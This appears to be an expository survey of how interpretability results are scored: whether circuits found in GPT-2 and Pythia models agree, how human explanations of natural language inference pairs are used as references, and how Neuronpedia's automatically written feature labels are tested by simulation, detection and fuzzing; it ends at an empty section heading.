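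The search removes a connection by replacing its signal with the one from a scrambled prompt. If the model's output barely changes, the connection stays out. The resulting circuits differed in structure. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had on average 37 per cent of their combined connections in common, but two from the same band shared only 39 per cent. The differences between bands are therefore little evidence that the model has one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

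To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five versions and added those that the search had selected for only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that version with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other versions ÷ gain on the same version

Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, a ratio of 0.97, and across the five models the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five versions alone recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

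The researchers also transplanted internal states between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band. This experiment is the best evidence for a single mechanism because it tests the model itself and does not depend on any of the 75 circuits.

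Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a difference between mechanisms, since otherwise finding none would be uninformative. They trained small networks on a task with two routes to an answer. The network had to copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair after another. They disabled groups of components to confirm that six of the networks used different components for the two routes, then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on those six. Transfer efficiency between the routes was −0.06, so connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when these are as distinct as in this artificial task.

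A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the same five models also found high transfer, between 0.94 and 0.99. However, whole circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, the copying circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common ones, but those found with common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Two circuits can evidently belong to the same mechanism but cover different amounts of it.

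When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in it, including connections that the search rejected, so an account gets credit for parts of the network that it leaves out. In the study's largest model, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Would two analysts file the same statement?

Mahale approaches circuits through the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic. If a provider bases its account on a circuit, a second competent analyst should be able to reach a compatible account.

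To test this, Mahale took the thousands of circuits that different search settings had produced for GPT-2 small and used a fixed program to turn each one into a short statement. The statement says whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which depends on how many components it involves. The flip rate, F, is the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements:

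F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts study the same model. Five report "early layers, distributed", three report "late layers, sparse" and two report "middle layers, moderate". Then

F = 1 − (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9) = 1 − 28 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.69

so about 69 per cent of pairs disagree. In Mahale's study the figure was 73.2 per cent. The commonest statement was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1 per cent of the results, and the next was "late layers, sparse", with 28.5 per cent.

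These two accounts contradict each other if each is meant to identify where the model mainly does the task. If each only describes some of the components that contribute, both could be true, since a large circuit centred on the early layers can contain a small one in the late layers.

Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if the commonest statement accounts for a large enough share of the analyses:

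share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

The tolerance, α, is the share of dissent a regulator will accept. At 20 per cent, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. GPT-2's 41.1 per cent fails at tolerances of 20, 10 and 5 per cent. The measure of success is the most influential setting, but requiring everyone to use the same one only reduces the flip rate to 59.4 per cent.

The criterion helps regulators because they do not have to decide which settings are right. But, as with repeated runs of SHAP, agreement does not prove correctness, and ten analysts who share a faulty tool would pass. In Mahale's study, every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did every random set of connections of that size, because a set that large touches nearly every component. A provider could therefore pass by filing a description so broad that it could not be wrong.

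Mahale's results do not mean that circuits are arbitrary. Among equal-sized pairs, 27 per cent disagreed about the layers, compared with 38 per cent for random sets of connections. Over half of the surviving results also rely on just one of the four measures of success, because nearly all the analyses that produced no usable circuit relied on the other three.

### One mechanism or many?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can describe the same mechanism. Mahale considered this objection and rejected it for GPT-2, on the grounds that the circuits there did not succeed on the same examples.

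| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word, with a smaller study of verb agreement | Choosing the right one of two names |
| What varied | How common the words were, and the sample of prompts | Seven kinds of search setting, including the sample of prompts |
| Shared connections | 37 to 76 per cent on average between bands, depending on the model | 4 per cent for the median pair |
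| Main test of function | Transfer to other inputs, and transplants of internal states | Success on the same examples |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 86 to 96 per cent on average, leaving out the smallest model | From 51 to 95 per cent, depending on size |

The low overlap in GPT-2 does not settle the dispute, because circuits can share very few connections and still produce the same answers. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied the same model and task and searched for a second circuit while penalising any connection already in the first. Each circuit chose the right name every time on its own, although the two shared only 4.1 per cent of their connections.

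Mahale's main evidence is a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two circuits agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, meaning both were right or both were wrong, but kappa was only 0.015. The circuits succeeded about equally often, but whether one succeeded on an example was largely unrelated to whether the other did.

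This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it does not show that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that cannot do the task will disagree at random, and neither is a good account of how the model does it. Kappa and the flip rate would be more informative if they were calculated only for circuits that pass a minimum level of accuracy. However, kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the larger and more accurate circuits, so weak circuits may not fully explain the disagreement.

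The same correction for chance weakens one of the arguments for a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in the four larger models. But two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. For accuracies between 86 and 96 per cent, the expected agreement is 76 to 92 per cent, and the observed agreement is hardly higher. Their case for a single mechanism depends on the transfer and transplant tests, which Mahale did not run.

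The two studies are compatible because varying the words does not change the copying mechanism, whereas varying the search settings also changes what counts as a circuit. Both studies are narrow. Bayat Makou and colleagues covered two simple tasks and one family of fairly small models. Mahale, whose study is narrower still, plans to repeat it on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one of the five models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied.

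Chen and colleagues go further than either and argue that several mechanisms operate side by side in the same model. Their own figures cast some doubt on this. When they removed only the first of their two circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, like high debts in the lending program, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the few shared connections are essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

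They also found a chain of three connections from input to output that was 87 per cent accurate on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at almost 100 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. A scorer who removed connections one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an account by showing that changing a group of neurons changes the model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

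The questions required two steps. For example, to answer who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model has to work out that the character is Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer "Simba". Across three models with one to two billion parameters, the method flipped the answer on 28 of 32 such questions, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

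The whole group was rarely necessary to flip the answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer for three of the ten flipped questions in Qwen3-1.7B, seven of ten in Llama-3.2-1B and seven of eight in Gemma-3-1B. In these cases, "changing these neurons flips the answer" is true of both subsets, so the accounts are compatible, but it is false that either subset is the only one the answer depends on.

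Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the intermediate one. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative.

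Simple addition would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so there are 220 smallest subsets, and many pairs of them share no neurons. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. The real neurons' effects were fairly close to additive. Two disjoint subsets may therefore be parts of one mechanism that adds up the neurons' effects, and a scorer would then be wrong to count them as two.

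Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an account can pass a test for the wrong reason. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because their activations are nearly the same for every question. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no sign that it carries information about any particular capital, even though the zeroing result alone would suggest that the neurons hold information about the answer.

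These experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz changed neurons only at the last word of the prompt. The subset results apply only to the 12 neurons chosen in advance, so they cannot show how many alternatives exist in the rest of the model.

### Test for equivalence before counting

A scorer should check whether two circuits do the same thing before counting them as one account or two. Comparing their diagrams is unreliable because circuits that share few connections can give the same answers. But two circuits for one task are not always versions of a single mechanism, as the networks with two routes show.

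The scorer should first check that each circuit can do the task, because a circuit that performs at chance cannot be an account of it. The scorer should then run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other and correct their agreement for chance. If the circuits behave alike, an account that names either should get the same credit, and a claim that one is the only circuit should lose marks. If they behave differently, each needs its own evidence.

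Two accounts can match on every output and still differ in their intermediate steps, as the two formulas for exclusive-or do. The comparison therefore has to include those steps, for example by transplanting values. How closely the steps must match depends on what the account claims. "The network sorts the list", for instance, can be true of two networks that sort it in different ways.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two models without first describing what either does. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to its parent's than to the other model's. If the two models share a mechanism, the variants should not be consistently closer to either one. The score runs from 0 for different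 mechanisms to 1 for the same one.

The score was tested on networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the networks' algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. The score can therefore show that two accounts agree in outline but differ in detail.

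On the task with two names, the GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared across families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Findings about circuits in one family may therefore not hold for the other. A weakness of the method is that researchers must already have found a model's circuit to know which components lie outside it, and a different search might have found a different circuit.

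## Human explanations of sentence pairs: scoring against several references

Researchers can't run a prose explanation to test it, as they can with a circuit, so they usually score it by comparing it with explanations that people have written. Natural language inference is a good task for studying this kind of scoring, because researchers have collected several human explanations for each of thousands of items. In this task, a person or model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

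Suppose the premise is "A man in boots is asleep on a park bench" and the hypothesis is "A barefoot man is playing tennis indoors". The label is contradiction, for at least three correct reasons: the man is asleep, he is outdoors, and he is wearing boots. Any one would be enough, so this is another case of overdetermination.

### Three explanations for each pair

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a reason. The researchers collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

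The standard for a correct explanation depended on the label. For contradiction and neutral pairs, one sufficient point earned full marks, so any of the three reasons about the man on the bench would qualify. For entailment, the worker had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not state, and an explanation with k of the n required points scored k/n. Camburu and colleagues marked 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6 per cent overall and 19.6 per cent for entailment, where workers often gave only one of the required points.

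Marking by hand is slow, so the researchers also tried BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a text shares with its references. The third human explanation of each pair scored 22.51 against the first two. Their first model scored almost the same, 22.40, against the same two references. But when they marked its explanations by hand, only 35 per cent were correct, even though they counted only pairs that the model had labelled correctly. Another model scored 27.58, well above the human figure, and 64 per cent of its explanations were correct.

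Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU is unreliable for this task. It ranked their three main models correctly, so it may be useful for comparing similar systems, but it can't show that a model explains as well as a person. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers who evaluate on e-SNLI instead draw 50 to 100 reference explanations at random and compare them with the system's by hand.

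### How much people's reasons differ

*LiTEx* (2025) sorts the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict, information missing from the premise, and world knowledge. For 61 per cent of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one kind. Two annotators who sorted a separate sample agreed closely (kappa 0.86). In one example, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one argued that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

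In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected at least ten explanations for each of the 122 sentence pairs in their LiveNLI dataset. They found very different reasons for the same label in only 16 pairs, or 13 per cent. They counted explanations as different if these focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. Much of the gap between 13 and 61 per cent probably comes from how each study defined a difference, although the sentence pairs and writers also differed.

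In LiveNLI, each writer also chose the label. The e-SNLI workers justified a label someone else had chosen, so their explanations don't record why anyone chose it. When LiveNLI writers disagreed about the label, they were often answering different questions. One premise says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis says that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. Some writers considered whether the following was very large, and others considered whether the stance was the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of difference in 28 of the 122 pairs. Van Fraassen described the same situation, in which the same words express more than one question.

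Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted explanations from LiveNLI and VariErr, a similar dataset, into the same eight kinds of reasoning. They compared the explanations of four annotators in each dataset. When all four chose the same label, two of their explanations still used different kinds of reasoning 38 per cent of the time in LiveNLI and 24 per cent in VariErr.

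People also gave similar reasons for different labels. One hypothesis says that an author's hunches were unrealistic. One person chose neutral because the premise doesn't say how plausible the hunches were. Another chose contradiction because the premise doesn't say that they were unrealistic. The second reason is true, but it doesn't support the label, because a premise does not contradict everything it leaves out. A scorer therefore has to check the reason together with the label.

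### Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

When people disagree, some of them may be wrong. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose, which gave 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

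The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one pair, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted this reason. Another chose contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents and not $5, but later rejected that explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. Contradiction is therefore an error under the rule, but a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it. The rule gives the better result here, since a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum.

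By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15 per cent) were errors. The pairs still had 1.5 labels each on average, so the annotators themselves judged much of the disagreement to be legitimate. Agreement about the labels was 0.35 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations that their own writers rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead removed those that most of the other annotators rejected.

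The rise to 0.69 is weak evidence that the removed explanations were wrong. Removing whatever the majority rejects will usually increase agreement, even if the minority was right. The other annotators rejected 92 explanations for neutral labels that the writers still accepted, and either side could be right. Writers may also misjudge their own explanations, by defending a mistake or giving up a sound reason after reading everyone else's. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats the judgements as imperfect measurements and uses the two rounds to estimate how difficult each pair is and how the annotators consistently differ.

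### Best match, pooling and weighting

Once there are several references, the scorer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose four annotators explain the pair about the man on the bench, and make these points:

| | Asleep | Outdoors | Wearing boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | ✓ | | |
| Annotator 2 | ✓ | | |
| Annotator 3 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Annotator 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

One option is to compare an account with each reference separately and keep the best score. *LiTEx* does this for explanations written by language models, using several measures of similarity in wording and meaning. In this example, the score is the share of the account's points that the reference contains. An account that mentions the outdoor setting and the boots gets 2 out of 2, because annotator 4 made both points.

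A weakness of best match, however, is that the score depends on how the points are divided among annotators. If annotator 2, rather than annotator 4, had mentioned the boots, the same account would get only 1 out of 2, because no single annotator would have made both of its points, though both would still be among the references.

Pooling avoids this by treating all the references as one collection, so the account gets 2 out of 2 whoever mentioned the boots. But BLEU pools words and phrases rather than points. It counts how many of an account's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, appear in at least one reference. Suppose two references are "a man who is asleep cannot play tennis" and "a man in boots is not barefoot". Every word and five of the six word pairs in "a man in boots cannot play tennis" appear in these references, but it is a bad reason, since people can play tennis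 in boots. "Sleeping people don't do sports" is a good reason but shares no words with either reference.

A third option is to give more credit for points that more people made. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, developed this approach, called the Pyramid method, to score summaries of news stories. They argued that no single best summary exists. Annotators break several human summaries into separate points, and each point's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For a new summary,

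score = total weight of its points ÷ highest total possible with that number of points

A point that appears in none of the human summaries has a weight of zero.

The same formula works for explanations. All four annotators said the man is asleep, two said he is outdoors and one mentioned the boots, so these points have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The highest possible total for two points is 4 + 2 = 6. An account with the two least common points totals 2 + 1 = 3 and scores 3/6, while an account with the two most common points scores 6/6.

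| Account | Best match | Pooled points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is outdoors and wearing boots | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3/6 |
| He is asleep and outdoors | 2/2 | 2/2 | 6/6 |

Every point in both accounts is correct, and each is enough to establish the contradiction. Weighting halves the first account's score only because fewer people thought of its points.

This makes sense for summaries, which have to leave most of the story out. If four people each write a 100-word summary and all mention that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, that fact probably belongs in a summary. The method also allows for several equally good summaries. With two points in the top tier and four in the next, six different four-point summaries get full marks. But the method treats two points as interchangeable only if they are equally common.

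For explanations, the weights measure how readily a reason comes to mind. That may matter to someone choosing an explanation for the public, but it doesn't affect whether the reason is correct. The weights also depend on who the annotators are. Hong and colleagues found that one LiveNLI annotator relied on background knowledge, such as customs and typical causes, in 54 per cent of explanations, and another in only 16 per cent. Replacing one with the other could change the weights without changing which reasons are correct.

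### What a longer list cannot fix

Adding references makes the list of points longer but never complete. Nenkova and Passonneau found between 34 and 40 different points in sets of four 100-word summaries, and about 60 in sets of ten. One summary scored 0.76 against three references but 0.52 against nine, partly because some facts it left out turned out to be common among the nine.

As references are added, the ranking of summaries stabilizes before the list of points does. The method misjudged how two summaries compared 35 per cent of the time with one reference and 10 per cent of the time with five. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend using four or five references. However, they measured these errors against the method's own results with nine references, so the figures show that the ranking becomes stable but not whether it is correct.

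A correct point outside the list can lower an account's score. In the example, "he is asleep" scores 4/4 on its own. If the account adds that nobody plays tennis on a bench, which is true but not on the list, the score drops to 4/6. Adding a false point would have the same effect.

*LiTEx* also measures how well models cover the range of human reasons, which the best-match score does not measure. It places every explanation on a two-dimensional map, with similar meanings close together, and draws an outline around the model's explanations for each pair. When GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, was given only the sentences and the label, its outline contained all the human explanations in 1.9 per cent of pairs. This rose to 10.7 per cent when the prompt described the eight kinds of reasoning. In both conditions, only about 6 per cent of the area inside the model's outline overlapped with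 the area of the human explanations. The map can't show whether the rest contains mistakes or correct reasons that the three human writers missed.

More references also bring in more mistakes. If one reference in ten is wrong and the mistakes are independent, 27 per cent of sets of three and 65 per cent of sets of ten will contain at least one wrong reference. Best match is especially vulnerable because an account that repeats a single wrong reference gets full marks.

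### Dropping the references

Some researchers ask judges to assess explanations directly. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to compare a person's explanation of an e-SNLI label with one by GPT-3, an early language model. After the researchers improved the examples in GPT-3's prompt, the workers preferred the human explanation 49.6 per cent of the time and GPT-3's 40.7 per cent, with 9.7 per cent ties. They therefore found the model's explanation at least as good as the reference about half the time, and a score for similarity to the reference could easily penalise it in those cases.

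But the workers often disagreed about which explanation was better. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether single explanations were acceptable, the answers correlated more strongly with good grammar (0.31) than with support for the label (0.22). Using judges can therefore favor plausible explanations, as scoring against references can.

Some evidence also favours keeping references. *WikiWhy* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 9,000 questions about causes and effects, each with a human explanation. Three students rated whether models' explanations resembled the human ones and whether they were correct, and the two ratings correlated at 0.82. Resemblance may be a reasonable guide to correctness on such questions. But the same students gave both ratings and could see the reference as they did so, which may have made them less willing to accept a different explanation.

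*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that automatic scores that use no references have a further problem. Such a score depends only on the input and the text under evaluation, so for each input some text must get the highest possible score. That text is in effect a hidden reference generated by the model inside the score, and a system does well by producing something close to it.

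To test this, Deutsch and colleagues searched for the texts that three such scores rated highest. They then used these texts as references and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled them. The results correlated with the original scores at 0.95 and 0.92 on average for two translation scores and 0.88 for a summary score. The hidden reference can also be wrong. One translation score rated "he has only one powerful cat" above the correct "he only has quite a hangover", because the German word *Kater* means both "cat" and "hangover". For German to English, the same score rated all but one of the translation systems above the human translations.

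The bias was weaker in the translation score trained on human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study that found no sign that the bias distorted one score's ranking of systems. They studied only translation and summaries, but their argument applies to any automatic judge that sees only the item and the explanation. If the judge gives its highest score to the explanation that the man is asleep, it may score the one about his boots too low. The scorer would then in effect be relying on a single reference that they could not read.

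To test a language model as a judge of explanations, Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4, released in 2023, how likely it was that each VariErr explanation made sense for its label. They used its answers to rank the labels from most to least suspect. Of the 100 most suspect labels, 46 were errors, compared with 47 when they ranked by the other annotators' votes. Over the whole ranking, GPT-4 did worse than the votes, with an average precision of 31 per cent against 47. A random order scored 15.

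At least 43 of GPT-4's 54 false alarms were valid labels on sentence pairs with more than one valid label, so it had the most trouble where several answers were correct. The annotators' votes had the same weakness. Newer models may well do better. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4 favours explanations like its own, because people wrote all the explanations.

### Good reasons and the model's reasons

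All of these scores measure whether an explanation gives a good reason for the label, not whether it reflects how the model chose that label. Camburu and colleagues describe a network that saw only the hypothesis and still chose the right label 67 per cent of the time, because some words are clues to the label. In SNLI, for instance, "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise.

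Suppose the premise is that a man is inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping. People will explain the contradiction by saying that nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep. That cannot explain the network's prediction, because the network was never given the premise. A faithful account might be that the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", but this would score badly however many human references were used, since people don't give such reasons.

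Asking for an explanation helps expose a model that relies only on such clues. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, about 7 of the first 100 were correct, whereas a similar network got 66 of the 100 labels right. But a model given both sentences could learn to write human-sounding reasons while choosing its labels from clues. In the researchers' first full model, one part chose the label and passed it to another part, which wrote the explanation, so the explanation had no influence on the choice.

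Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, tested whether GPT-3.5 does the task in a way that people would find natural. They built a small model that compares phrases from the two sentences, such as the verbs, and labels the pair a contradiction if any two phrases contradict each other. Its labels and explanations did not closely resemble GPT-3.5's. Braun and Kunz call their hypothesis oversimplified, so GPT-3.5 may still use a more complicated version of it. Even if the resemblance had been close, researchers would still have to change the input or GPT-3.5's internal state and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, as with circuits.

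## Feature labels on Neuronpedia: scoring without a reference

People can explain a pair of sentences just by reading it, but the features inside a language model are harder to explain because there are millions of them and nobody knows in advance what any of them responds to. Researchers therefore test a feature's description by checking whether someone who reads it can predict where the feature is active.

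Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, publishes such descriptions, known as labels, and lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other directions. Many of the features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model usually writes the labels. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B "references to scoring metrics or assessments in the context of evaluations".

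### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic method at OpenAI. They applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the reader of the labels. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe it, the researchers ran 60,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL, each 64 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short label. It then received only the label and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. This step is called simulation, and the score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations:

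r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all the tokens in all the excerpts. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

Suppose a feature's label is "dates in legal text", and a contract contains the words "signed on 4 May 1998". For simplicity, the score here uses only these five tokens:

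| | signed | on | 4 | May | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Predicted from "dates in legal text" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted from "years in legal text" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first label scores 80 ÷ √(72 × 100) ≈ 0.94, and the second scores 0.79. The second label is correct, since the feature does respond to years in legal text, but it scores lower because it is incomplete. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, because correlation depends on the pattern of activations, not their scale.

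OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. A low score does not always mean that the label is bad. The neuron may be polysemantic, so that it needs several labels and no short one predicts it well. According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues also adjusted directions in the model to fit their labels better. In one layer this gave an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that label scores mix up the quality of the label with that of the feature, and proposes judging features without writing labels.

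To save money, Lee and colleagues still scored many of their labels against a reference, by measuring how closely they resembled the labels GPT-4 had written for OpenAI. This has the same weakness as comparing explanations of sentence pairs with a human answer, since a correct label could score poorly if it describes something GPT-4 missed.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and says which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the label. With "dates in legal text" as the label and square brackets as the marks,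 the items might be:

| Test | Excerpt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The lease began on 4 May 1998. | Yes |
| Detection | Stir in the flour and a pinch of salt. | No |
| Fuzzing | The lease began on [4 May 1998]. | Yes |
| Fuzzing | Stir [in] the flour and a [pinch] of salt. | No |

Fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia are balanced accuracies, which Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page defines as

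balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected)

If the scorer accepts 90 of 100 active excerpts and rejects 80 of 100 inactive ones, the label scores 0.85. If the scorer accepts every excerpt, the label scores 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Across 800 labels, the rankings from simulation had a correlation of 0.75 with those from fuzzing, but only 0.44 with those from detection. People's ratings of a smaller set of labels agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

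### High on one test and low on another

One of Paulo and colleagues' labels scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It described the feature as responding to "verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The feature was active on the word "is" in sentences such as "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the scorer saw "is" marked and correctly accepted it as a linking verb. In detection, nothing was marked and most English prose contains linking verbs, so the label did little to help the scorer tell which excerpts activated the feature.

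According to another label, the feature responded to web addresses containing query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. This label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked pieces of web addresses from marked pieces of other text, while a simulator had to predict which parts of each address activated the feature, which the label did not specify.

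Both labels are accurate but incomplete. The label about verbs describes the right tokens but leaves out the context, while the label about web addresses describes the right kind of text but not the exact tokens. A single score can therefore mislead readers unless they know whether it tests the tokens or the context. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

### Broad and narrow labels

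The choice of excerpts can also determine which of two labels for the same feature scores higher. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Suppose half the active excerpts contain "don't stop" and half contain "won't stop", and the scorer applies each label perfectly. The balanced accuracy then depends on the inactive excerpts:

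| Label | Inactive excerpts without "stop" | Inactive excerpts with "stop", such as "bus stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad label scores higher than the narrow one in the first column and lower in the second. It also ties with the complete label in the first column, because none of those excerpts reveals its mistake. Most scoring is closer to the first column, since randomly chosen text rarely contains the word in question. EleutherAI says simulation also favours broad labels, and suggests taking inactive excerpts from text that activates similar features.

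The choice of active excerpts also matters. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations were on the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A label based only on those activations described them correctly and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the explainer model received examples from the whole range of activations, it added words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

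Sampling the whole range can also produce a vague label. For another feature, it produced a general description of prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.57 and 0.54 on the two tests. Using only the strongest examples produced a label about food, which scored 0.89 on both.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

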